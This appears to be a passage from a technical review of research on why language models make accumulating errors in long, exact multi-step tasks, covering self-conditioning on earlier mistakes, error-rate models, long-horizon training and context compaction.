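Recent progress has been fastest on MRCR. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a compilation of published scores from March, lists scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro near a million tokens on the version with eight similar requests. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores of 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on contexts between 512,000 and a million tokens.

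This gain did not come from a larger window, because GPT-5.4 already accepted a million tokens and Artificial Analysis lists the same figure for Astra. At a required score of 90%, GPT-5.6 Sol's effective length on this test was roughly half a million tokens, and Astra's is about the whole window. Epoch AI reports similar growth in an undated analysis of two long-context benchmarks, where the length at which the best models scored 80% had risen more than 250-fold in nine months, much faster than the windows had grown.

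Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, suggested that OpenAI may have overcome a persistent problem with long contexts. He may be right about finding a passage, though OpenAI ran the tests itself and reported the best score across all levels of reasoning effort. It is less clear that Astra can use what it finds equally well at every length. In experiments by Du and colleagues, Llama recited its evidence almost perfectly but still got many of the problems wrong. A better test would give Astra the same problems with increasing amounts of filler and measure how often it solves them.

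### From longer contexts to longer chains

Some models can do exact work in a very long context. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that model family, describes an agent that finished a Pokémon game. To cross mazes, the agent called a separately prompted version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often had to reason over more than 100,000 tokens. It found routes of up to 50 moves, and in extreme cases 150. The agent also kept to its long-term goals despite setbacks, some of which it had hallucinated. These examples include no comparison with shorter contexts, so they show that such work is possible but not how many extra mistakes the length causes.

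In a chain, those extra mistakes appear as a rising per-step error rate. Suppose a model errs on 0.1% of steps at the start and this rate rises linearly, doubling by step 500. The 50% horizon is then about 470 steps, compared with 693 if the rate stayed at 0.1%. A harness that kept the context short would recover the roughly 220 lost steps, but the model would still make the errors it makes in a short context.

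Some models fail even when the context is too short for its length to explain much. Qwen3-32B usually got the running total wrong within 15 turns, when its context was still short. The small models that Meyerson and colleagues tested on the Tower of Hanoi also made mistakes, even though every call had a very short context.

Some of the accuracy lost as the context grows may be caused by the model's earlier mistakes rather than by length. By the hundredth turn of the running-total task, the context is longer and also likely to contain totals that the model got wrong. Separating the two effects requires a history of the same length with the mistakes corrected. Padding the context with Shakespeare or blank spaces is not enough, because the padding contains none of the model's own errors.

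## How a model's own earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues created histories of this kind for the running-total task. The task needs neither planning nor knowledge, so a model that fails at it has made an error in carrying out a plan it already has. Sinha and colleagues suspect that such errors also explain many failures on long puzzles, which other researchers had taken as evidence that models cannot reason.

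Accuracy was recorded at every turn, along with the first mistake in each run. An answer counted as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one early mistake did not make all the later answers count as wrong. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on, which means the models were getting worse at the individual step.

### Rewriting the history

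To find out why accuracy drops over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers of their own, in the same format and with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The context was about equally long in every version. If a model did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 after a fully correct history, the length of the context caused the drop. If accuracy dropped further when the history contained errors, the errors caused the additional drop.

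Sinha and colleagues found both effects. With a correct history, smaller models lost accuracy by turn 100 and larger ones lost less. Three open models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed close to perfect. All three got worse when the history contained errors, and more errors reduced accuracy further. Greater size therefore largely removed the effect of length, at least over 100 turns, but did not remove self-conditioning. At one point they describe self-conditioning as increasing with size. They suggest that it comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. A model that is better at continuing patterns may also be more likely to keep making mistakes when its history contains them.

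The harm depends on how strongly the error rate responds to past errors. Suppose the error rate at each turn is *e* plus *c* times the share of earlier answers that were wrong. If *c* is below 1, the rate eventually settles at the value *x* for which *x* = *e* + *cx*, so *x* = *e*/(1 − *c*). With *e* = 1% and *c* = 0.5, the model ends up with an error rate of 2%, twice what it would be without self-conditioning. If *c* is 1 or more, the rate keeps rising until nearly every answer is wrong. In the experiment with rewritten histories, the slope of the error rate at turn 100 against the share of errors in the history estimates *c*. But those errors were artificial, and a model's natural mistakes may do more or less harm.

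### Thinking models and other remedies

Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with thinking models, which reason in writing before they answer. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the history was correct or entirely wrong, so *c* was about zero.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. First, reinforcement learning may weaken a model's tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Second, the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may treat each turn as a new problem. They read the models' reasoning and found no references to earlier answers. A model that ignores its last total has to add up all the numbers again. It can do so here because every word is still in the context, but it couldn't in a task where the earlier answers were the only record of the work.

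Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma 3 models still made more errors after a history containing errors, even when the history included matching reasoning written by a program. This suggests that a model's training matters more than whether it writes out its reasoning. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Gemma models had their earlier reasoning in the context and the Qwen models did not.

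Sinha and colleagues deleted old turns from the context of Gemma 3 12B and found that the model did better the fewer turns it could see. Deleting turns also shortens the context, so it is unclear from this trial how much of the gain came from hiding mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues also told models to check their previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checking used up their context windows and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and they sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) gives another reason to doubt simple requests for self-correction. A large model called Hy3 scored eight points higher on school mathematics problems when asked to reconsider its answers. Among the answers that could be compared, the whole gain came from repairing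 the format, and none of the answers themselves had changed. The paper describes this part of its evidence as exploratory.

### How many steps fit into one answer

In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words in one message and asked only for the final sum. They looked for the most words a model could handle while still being right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could add more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, could add over 100.

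The table's last column gives the error rate each result would imply if errors were independent and the model never corrected any.

| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Thinking models can correct themselves before they answer, so the rates reflect only the errors that remain after any correction. The rates are also imprecise because cost limited the tests of leading models to between 20 and 50 samples.

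Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either test on 2026 models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) provides some evidence about newer systems by asking models to write code for three-dimensional worlds in which each event has to cause the next. GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 running in the Claude Code harness, scored only about a fifth as well on chains of 13 stages as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell least when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, so the harness affected how quickly performance fell. Long chains still cause trouble for leading models, but the result doesn't show whether self-conditioning is the reason, because longer chains may also have been harder in other ways and nobody rewrote the histories.

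Sinha and colleagues note that their task is synthetic and that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long practical tasks. They also acknowledge that their measure of task accuracy gives no credit for correcting an earlier mistake, and that in the single-message test a model could in theory learn to add a whole list at once instead of number by number. The turn-by-turn task doesn't allow this shortcut, since each word arrives only after the previous answer. To address the problem in the single-message test, they tried chains of 2 × 2 matrix products, which are generally believed to lack such a shortcut. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but the models did much better with it.

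To see whether self-conditioning matters outside their own task, they searched another group's collection of failed agent runs from three benchmarks for cases where the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake or misjudged its progress because of its own earlier output. They estimate that this happened in 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop), and about 20% in GAIA (questions for general assistants). They warn that it is hard to judge objectively whether a step in these tasks was correct. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know any better, in which case it would do so even without seeing its first attempt. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to how often self-conditioning could be involved.

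### Mistakes that persist without causing new ones

A mistake can ruin a long run without making other mistakes more likely. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. Without intervention, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by ten, after at least 100 steps. In all 20 runs, the numbers were still exactly ten too high about 18 steps later. The model kept adding one correctly, so all these later answers would have been right by the turn-by-turn measure that Sinha and colleagues used.

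In the two-state model of error and recovery, *e* had stayed the same but *r* was zero. When Serval placed a reminder of the correct number before every message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps. The reminder came from software that already had the correct number.

Serval also inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the numbering then failed in every run. On one of the two machines, the chance of a first numbering error was 0.7% per step, but 63% of all lines were misnumbered. The first error came after about 140 steps on average, and nearly every line after it was wrong. Counting wrong lines would therefore greatly overstate how often the model made new mistakes.

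### Correcting the history when the mistake has had effects

In the running-total task, an error exists only in the history, so correcting the history removes it completely. An agent that uses tools may also have sent an email or changed a database by mistake. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when someone corrects the history but not these effects.

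In their first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up values and committing them. The researchers stopped 319 runs after an agent had committed a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from that point with different versions of the history. The grid itself still held the wrong value. When the history included a note that described the mistake and gave the correct value, 66% of the next few entries ended up right, compared with 51% for an equally long note with no useful content. When the researchers rewrote the history as if the agent had committed the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%.

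The false history contained the right value and no visible error, yet it did more harm than the original one. A likely reason is that it gave the models no sign that anything still needed repair. But the two edits also differed in other ways, including who appeared to have written them and their position in the context, so the experiment can't prove this explanation. Many runs also reached the 24-step limit, which may have exaggerated the difference.

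The second experiment stopped an agent just after it had changed some data in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. The experiment varied whether the change was present as well as whether the history reported success or failure. When the change was missing, agents completed 28% of tasks if the history reported success and 45% if it reported failure. When the change was present, they completed 49% after a report of success and 38% after a report of failure.

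Such false records also arise without any editing. In 393 of the 1,074 grid tasks that agents declared finished, the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own record listed as successfully set. A harness that removes mistakes from the history to prevent self-conditioning must therefore also undo their effects or leave an accurate note of them.

### Wrong assumptions in conversation

People often explain what they want over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) examined how this affects a model's answers. They split each of 600 complete instructions, covering six kinds of task including programming and school mathematics, into small pieces. One problem asks how long it takes to make 60 snowballs if some melt along the way. In the split version, the first message asks only when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, and later messages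 give the production rate, the target and the melting. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

All 15 models did worse when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once, by 39% on average, even though they could try again after each new piece. As a control, Laban and Hayashi listed all the pieces in a single message. Performance was then 95.1% of what it had been with the original instruction, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.

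The loss came mostly from inconsistency. For each instruction, the researchers compared a model's 90th-percentile score with its 10th-percentile score over ten conversations. The higher score fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the two more than doubled. The researchers found that models often proposed a full solution too early, filled in missing details with guesses, and kept relying on those guesses after the user had supplied the facts.

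*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to the interaction between model and user. It argues that the model is capable enough but misunderstands what the user intends, and reports that a method designed to correct this misunderstanding reduces the losses. This explanation fits the good results with the single list.

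Another trial by Laban and Hayashi suggests that the conversation does harm even after the user's intent is clear. They added a last message that repeated every piece of information. GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same information in a single message with no earlier conversation. The 14-point gap must come from what was already in the context, which included the model's own wrong attempts. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn raised the score only to 65.3. Unlike Sinha and colleagues, they did not replace the wrong attempts with correct ones, so length and other features of the conversation may account for some of the gap.

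The thinking models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their answers were a third longer on average, which gave them more room for assumptions. They could have ignored their earlier answers and worked only from the user's messages, as the Qwen3 models seem to have done with the running total. So the resistance to wrong numbers that Sinha and colleagues found does not seem to extend to wrong assumptions about what a user wants. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer training may have changed this.

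### What training on long tasks changes

Reinforcement learning may help models withstand their own errors, but training them on longer tasks is difficult because a model learns from success, and success is rare on long tasks. A model that gets 80% of steps right completes about a third of five-step tasks without an error, but only 3.5% of 15-step tasks and about one in 70,000 tasks of 50 steps. If the reward comes only at the end, nearly all the long attempts get the same low reward.

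To isolate this problem, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks that had the same decision rules and kind of reasoning and differed only in how many actions they required. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. Agents rarely found a successful sequence of actions, and it was hard to work out which actions had led to success or failure. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a third-party summary, the main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model.

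Reducing the number of steps made training stable again. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes two ways to do this, by letting the agent use actions that combine several steps and by dividing the goal into subgoals. Both improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained on shorter versions of a task could often handle longer ones without further training.

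Another method, used in *h1* (2025), is to join simple problems into chains, so that each problem depends on the one before, and to lengthen the chains as the model improves. *h1* proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that training on the full length from the start requires a number of attempts that grows exponentially with length. Lengthening the chains gradually avoids this growth. *R-Horizon* (2025) also reports that training on chained problems makes models better at long reasoning.

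Some of the difficulty may come from the training algorithm. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) makes small changes to a model's parameters and judges each change by the result of the whole task, without assigning credit to individual actions. The paper argues that this removes one source of difficulty that grows with task length, but does not claim that its Sudoku tests prove it.

Practice on short tasks doesn't always carry over to long ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B learned from examples to do four-step tasks perfectly, but it then completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Self-conditioning is not needed to explain this drop, because even when the researchers supplied the correct earlier actions, the model chose the right action only 68.8% of the time on steps five to eight of the eight-step tasks. Four steps at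 that accuracy give a 22% chance of success, close to the observed 25%. The model was able to learn the longer tasks when it was trained on tasks of the full length. These tasks, unlike those Kim and colleagues designed, gave the model more to keep track of as they got longer, which may be why the skill did not transfer.

Developers can also train models to recover from mistakes. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains a model to continue from the openings of its own failed solutions and rewards it for reaching the right answer. Like DAgger, this method gives the model practice in situations that its own errors create. The researchers report that the model recovered better from misleading early reasoning after this training.

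However, more persistence can be a disadvantage. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on recordings of different lengths. Those trained on the longest recordings were the most persistent in recovering from errors, but on some easy tasks they kept working after they had a good solution and sometimes broke it. On one such task, they succeeded in three of eight attempts, while agents trained on shorter recordings succeeded in five.

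The Qwen3 results are strong evidence that self-conditioning is not a fundamental limit of transformers, because training removed it, although they come from one family of models and one simple task. Self-conditioning may well be fundamental to models that learn only by imitating text, since it seems to follow from that goal, but this doesn't apply to models that have also had reinforcement learning.

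A better objection is that training may remove the defect only up to the task lengths used in training. If each extra step multiplied the amount of training needed, the defect would remain in practice even if training could remove it in principle. The mathematical model in *h1* shows how this could happen, but also that gradually lengthening the training tasks can prevent it. Kim and colleagues found that training on short tasks can carry over to longer ones when the rules stay the same, but their tasks were far shorter than the thousands of steps at which a small error rate becomes decisive. Even without self-conditioning, a model would still make errors after a perfectly correct history, so these errors are a more likely source of a fundamental limit.

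## Whether exact step-by-step work has a ceiling

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) argued that models fail on long exact tasks because their reasoning breaks down. The researchers gave thinking models increasingly large versions of puzzles with known solution methods, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Putting the method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not help.

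Critics replied that some of these failures had nothing to do with reasoning. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens per move, listing them takes over 300,000 tokens, more than the models could write in one answer. In another puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, it has no solution, yet the test counted such cases as failures. Critics also argued that writing out thousands of moves tests execution rather than reasoning. In *A model of errors in transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) point out that models can easily write programs that solve such puzzles.

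Output limits don't explain all the failures, because the models already failed at ten disks, which take only 1,023 moves. Raju and Netrapalli asked newer models for just the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They labelled the disks in random order to rule out memorised solutions, and gave a simple rule for which disk to move at each turn. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew. They attribute this to small random errors that accumulate, whereas Shojaee and colleagues read a similar result as failed reasoning. Accuracy fell in much the same way when models only had to write a list in reverse order, which favours accumulated errors as the explanation because the task takes no planning.

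*Faith and Fate* had started a similar debate two years earlier. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 got only 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples included every intermediate step. They concluded that transformers match patterns of calculation from their training instead of learning the general method, and that early errors then cause errors in later steps. These experiments predate models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing, so they can't show what such training achieves.

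### The Deterministic Horizon

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the most detailed case that the limit lies in the model. They argue that transformers lose track of an exact state after roughly 19 to 31 steps. In their main task, a model must put a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours, writing out the whole list after every swap. A puzzle's length is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. A program applies the model's swaps to the original list and checks whether the result is exactly right.

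GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. Its 50% horizon was about 22 swaps. Across all twelve models, the horizon ranged from 19 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini.

The prompt requires the model to find the swaps as well as carry them out, so some failures may come from not finding the right swaps. But GPT-4o had similar horizons on tasks that specify every step, such as tracing the variables through a short program (19 steps).

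Guo and colleagues describe the error rate at step *d* as

*e*(*d*) = *e*<sub>0</sub> + *gd*,

where *e*<sub>0</sub> is the rate at the start and *g* is the amount it rises with each step. The chance of completing *d* steps without an error is then at most about exp(−*e*<sub>0</sub>*d* − *gd*²/2). For GPT-4o they estimate that *e*<sub>0</sub> is 2% and *g* is 0.1 percentage points, which gives a 50% horizon of 22 steps. A 95% chance of success is possible for only about two steps.

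If *g* were zero, the horizon would be 35 steps, so by this formula a harness that gave GPT-4o a fresh context at every step would add only about 12 steps. The 2% starting error rate would cause the remaining failures. That is about ten times the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured for small models on single moves of the Tower of Hanoi. But the estimates are indirect, because Guo and colleagues fitted both the starting rate and *g* to the share of puzzles solved. When they checked individual steps, they found errors on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed an error. Self-conditioning could explain this difference, but so could a mixture of easy and hard puzzles.

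### The proposed mechanism in attention

Guo and colleagues attribute the rising error rate to attention becoming diluted as the written solution grows. They measured how widely attention was spread in five open models. The spread increased with each step, and accuracy was lower where the spread was greater, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. But spread and accuracy both change with the number of steps, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The researchers calculate that the measured increase in spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in the error rate. Under their explanation, the rest would have to come from a loss of attention to the current list, which they did not measure.

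Guo and colleagues also derive a bound on how much information one attention layer can read at a time. For GPT-3's published dimensions, the bound is about 18,000 bits, while the order of a 16-item list takes only 44 bits to specify. The bound therefore doesn't explain the failures, and they acknowledge that they haven't rigorously linked it to their error formula.

In another trial they cut the context window of Llama-3.3-70B from 128,000 tokens to 8,000, and the horizon hardly changed. This is weak evidence that context doesn't matter, because the model's answers averaged only about 1,400 tokens and nearly all would have fitted in the smaller window anyway.

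### "Cannot" or "prefers not to"

A model might be able to track the list but keep its reasoning too short. Prompting it to reason longer or training it should then restore its accuracy, but neither should help much if it can't do the task. Guo and colleagues tested this on puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions raised it by 0.9 points. When the models could call a search program that solved the puzzle for them, accuracy rose from 17–42% to 76–94%.

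The results make it unlikely that the models merely prefer short answers, but they don't prove inability. A model may also fail because it has had too little practice, and training one small model to imitate 5,000 examples is little evidence either way. The lay summary of *The Deterministic Horizon* claims that training models harder "does not repair" the collapse, which goes well beyond this evidence. Guo and colleagues also chose the thresholds for their test. They treated a five-point gain from fine-tuning as the sign of a preference, yet telling the models the length of the shortest solution gained 5.7 points on average.

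The horizon also rose with size, from 20 steps for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 28 for the one with 70 billion. The four open models compared fit a curve in which the horizon grows as the 0.16th power of the number of parameters. If that curve holds, doubling the horizon would take about 76 times as many parameters, which would be slow and expensive but isn't a fixed ceiling.

The best-known figures come from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The newest of the twelve models tested was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and the test included none of the leading models of 2026. OpenAI's thinking models ran at medium effort. Guo and colleagues say in their conference slides that they would reconsider if a model without tools reached 76% to 94% accuracy beyond the horizon.

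### Two formulas for a sudden drop

Raju and Netrapalli offer a different account of why accuracy drops. They imagine a transformer that does a task perfectly and assume that the real model's parameters differ from it slightly. The real model's internal result is then a little off before each token. The token still comes out right unless this error exceeds a threshold, but the errors grow with the length of the task. If *a* is the accuracy on the whole task and *c* is its length, their formula is

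*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and γ is its incomplete version. The parameter *r* measures noise. It is the average squared error for a task of length one, as a fraction of the squared threshold. The parameter *q* is the number of directions in which an error can push the result, which roughly corresponds to the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one.

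For *q* = 2, the formula simplifies to *a* = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)). If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 1% at 1,000. Noise that grows steadily can therefore cause accuracy to appear to collapse suddenly.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with thinking on. It fitted most of the results well, and better than assuming a constant error rate per token. It failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro did ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, but it fitted when the prompt prescribed a method. A version in which errors at different places in the context are uncorrelated fits about as well, so the fit doesn't confirm the mechanism.

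Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *How Focused Are LLMs?*, instead propose that the tokens of an answer interfere with one another. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, without tools. One task was to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. For an answer of *N* tokens, their formula is

*a* = exp(−*bNm*<sup>*N*−1</sup>).

Here *b* is the error rate for a single token on its own, and *m* is the factor by which each additional token multiplies the error rate. If *m* is 1, there is no interference and the formula reduces to LeCun's exponential. With *b* = 0.001 and *m* = 1.05, accuracy is 95% for 20 tokens, 58% for 50 and practically zero for 100, compared with 90% for 100 tokens without interference.

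Accuracy typically dropped at lengths between about 10 and 100, far below the size of any context window. In the letter task, no letter's result depends on another's, so the drop can't come from earlier errors carrying into later steps. Hou and colleagues attribute it to interference between tokens through attention, which lets every token influence later ones. They model this with equations that physicists use for disordered magnets, which produce a curve shaped like the measured one. They infer the interference from that shape and do not observe it inside the models.

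The formula by Hou and colleagues predicts large gains from splitting a task. In the example above, five separate answers of 20 letters would all be right 78% of the time, ignoring mistakes in dividing and joining the string. If this formula is right, the ceiling is mostly a context-management problem for tasks that can be split. The formula by Guo and colleagues predicts a much smaller gain because its starting error rate is high.

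The formulas also differ in their predictions for very long tasks. Accuracy falls faster than an exponential according to Guo and colleagues, and faster still according to Hou and colleagues. In the formula by Raju and Netrapalli, it falls only as 1/*c*<sup>*q*</sup>. (They give an exponent twice as large, which doesn't follow from their formula.) The difference would matter when a system can check its results. If a model still succeeds 1% of the time at length 1,000, a few hundred attempts will probably include a correct one, but if its chance is practically zero, no realistic number of attempts will help.

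The way a model writes down its work can also change its error rate. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, which labeled each digit with its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

### Counting without writing anything down

Dai and Fan (2026) used counting as a minimal test of exact work in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. They gave more than 100 model variants lists such as "a, a, a" and asked for the number of items as a single number. They kept lengthening the lists while a model's error stayed below 5%.

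Every model counted exactly up to a limit far below its advertised context length, and beyond that limit mostly guessed round numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, often answered 500, 1,000 or 2,000 even when the true count was far from these. In a harder version, where models had to count matching records and ignore distractors, the best model was reliable up to 416 matches.

Gemma 3 27B, an open model, made its first error at 27 items. Dai and Fan found a signal inside the model that rose linearly with the count until the point where its answers went wrong. They conclude that models count by running through a limited set of internal states, much as a person counts on their fingers, rather than by applying a general rule. Changing the letter or the separator shifted the limit for several models, which supports this conclusion.

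However, this test measures counting without a written record. In Serval's experiment, Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, numbered 8,000 ledger records without a mistake when it could always see the last number it had written. So a limit on this kind of counting doesn't imply the same limit on written work. But Dai and Fan found that thinking versions of models, which had room to write, often used several times as many tokens for little or no gain. This may be because a model can easily lose its place when copying out a row of identical letters, whereas the ledger records arrived one at a time.

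The limit also depends on what else the model has to do. GPT-5.4-mini made more counting errors when the prompt also contained a reasoning or programming problem than when it contained irrelevant code of the same length. A harness could avoid these extra errors by putting the two tasks in separate calls.

### Why some horizons are tens of steps and others thousands

These limits seem to conflict with the thousands of additions that GPT-5 completed in the test by Sinha and colleagues.

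| Task | Model | Length reached | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering a list by swaps | GPT-4o | 22 swaps | 50% success |
| Reordering a list by swaps | DeepSeek-R1 | 29 swaps | 50% success |
| Adding numbers from one message | DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 numbers | 80% success |
| Adding numbers from one message | GPT-5 | 2,176 numbers | 80% success |
| Counting a repeated letter | Gemma 3 27B | 26 items | no error yet |

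The use of newer models explains only part of the difference. The same model, DeepSeek-R1, got more than three times as far on sums as on swaps, even though the criterion for sums was stricter.

A swap is a larger step than an addition because the model has to write out up to 16 items after each swap. An error rate of 2% per swap could therefore mean only about 0.13% per item. The model also has to choose its swaps, whereas it is given the numbers to add.

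A model can also take shortcuts with sums, because it can add numbers in any order, or add several groups in parallel and combine the results. The order of swaps matters, though, and most computer scientists believe that long chains of them can't be compressed into a fixed number of parallel operations. This limits a model most when it has to answer at once, because it can do the swaps in sequence if it writes out every intermediate state.

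The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on sums showed that reasoning in writing also matters a great deal. Guo and colleagues had all their models write down each state, but they capped visible answers at 8,192 tokens and did not try the highest reasoning effort.

The range of 19 to 31 steps therefore applies to certain models on certain tasks and is not a fixed limit of the transformer design. GPT-5's implied error rate on sums is roughly 200 times lower than GPT-4o's starting rate on swaps. None of these experiments establishes a minimum error rate, which a true ceiling would require.

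### What transformers can compute in principle

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much sequential calculation it can do before producing a token. Writing intermediate steps removes this restriction, because each new token gives the model another pass through its layers and a record of the last result. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) proved that transformers with enough intermediate steps can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

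This counts against the idea that the transformer design itself prevents long exact calculations. But such a proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, not whether training will find them or how often a model with slightly different parameters will make mistakes. The theorem would be equally true of two models of the same design if one erred once in ten steps and the other once in a billion. Raju and Netrapalli begin with a perfect transformer of this kind and model errors as the result of small departures from it.

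The proofs also assume that the model has as much room for intermediate steps as the calculation needs. A real context window is finite, so a model that keeps every step eventually runs out of space. A harness can avoid this by saving the current state and deleting old steps, but the model then depends on external software.

Writing the state down also protects it from some noise. Raju and Netrapalli note that choosing a token works as a form of error correction. If a model's internal result is slightly off but still closest to the token "7", the model writes an exact 7. Only errors large enough to change the token carry over into the text that the next step reads.

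### Whether random sampling makes errors certain

Language models choose their tokens at random. Under ordinary sampling, every wrong token has some chance of being chosen, so a long enough run will almost certainly contain one. Some people argue from this that errors are unavoidable, but it supports only the asymptotic claim, because the chance can be extremely small. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. If the right token's score is 32 higher than that of each of 100,000 others, the chance of picking one of the others is about one in a billion.

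Random token choice isn't the main cause of these failures. Guo and colleagues removed the randomness by always picking the most likely token, and their models still failed within tens of swaps. Dai and Fan found that beyond its limit, Gemma 3 27B often no longer assigned the correct number the highest probability, even when they supplied the beginning of a correctly formatted answer.

A learned model that always picks its most likely answer could in principle work indefinitely without a mistake. Suppose a harness shows the model only a running total and the next number to add, and the total wraps around to 0 after 999. With 1,000 possible totals and 199 possible numbers to add, there are 199,000 different inputs. If the model's most likely answer is right for all of them, and the hardware computes the same result each time, the model will never make an error, however long the sum becomes.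 (Guo and colleagues note that commercial services don't guarantee identical results.) If the answer is wrong for even one input, the model will repeat the error whenever that input comes up, even on a retry. When the context contains the full history, each step gives the model a new input, so checking a finite list of inputs can no longer guarantee that the model will stay correct.

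## What summaries, notes and fresh contexts repair

Agents that work for hours rarely keep their full history in the context, because it would outgrow the window and the model would lose accuracy well before that. The harness replaces the history with something shorter. This can undo the harm done by long contexts and by earlier mistakes still visible in them, but it can also remove information that a later step needs.

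### How each method shortens the context

In compaction, the harness asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarize the history so far. It then opens a new context with the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue. Most harnesses do this when the context window is 90% to 95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), though *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agents often start much earlier to avoid losing accuracy. Long tasks need several compactions. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that each summary is then the only record of the work it covers and the text from which the model writes the next summary. If one summary leaves out a detail, later summaries will usually lack it too.

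Pruning needs no model call. The harness deletes the output of old tool calls, such as the text of a file the agent opened earlier, and leaves a placeholder. The tool's name and arguments stay in the context, so the agent can see that it opened the file and can open it again. In the version Salle and colleagues tested, the harness keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output and prunes only if doing so frees at least 20,000 tokens.

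An agent can also write notes to files, such as a plan or a list of finished work, and read them when it needs them. Some harnesses save the entire history to disk before each compaction and tell the agent where to find it. The agent still has to notice that it lacks something and look in the right place. *Slipstream* warns that such searches can fail when the stored pieces are noisy or resemble one another.

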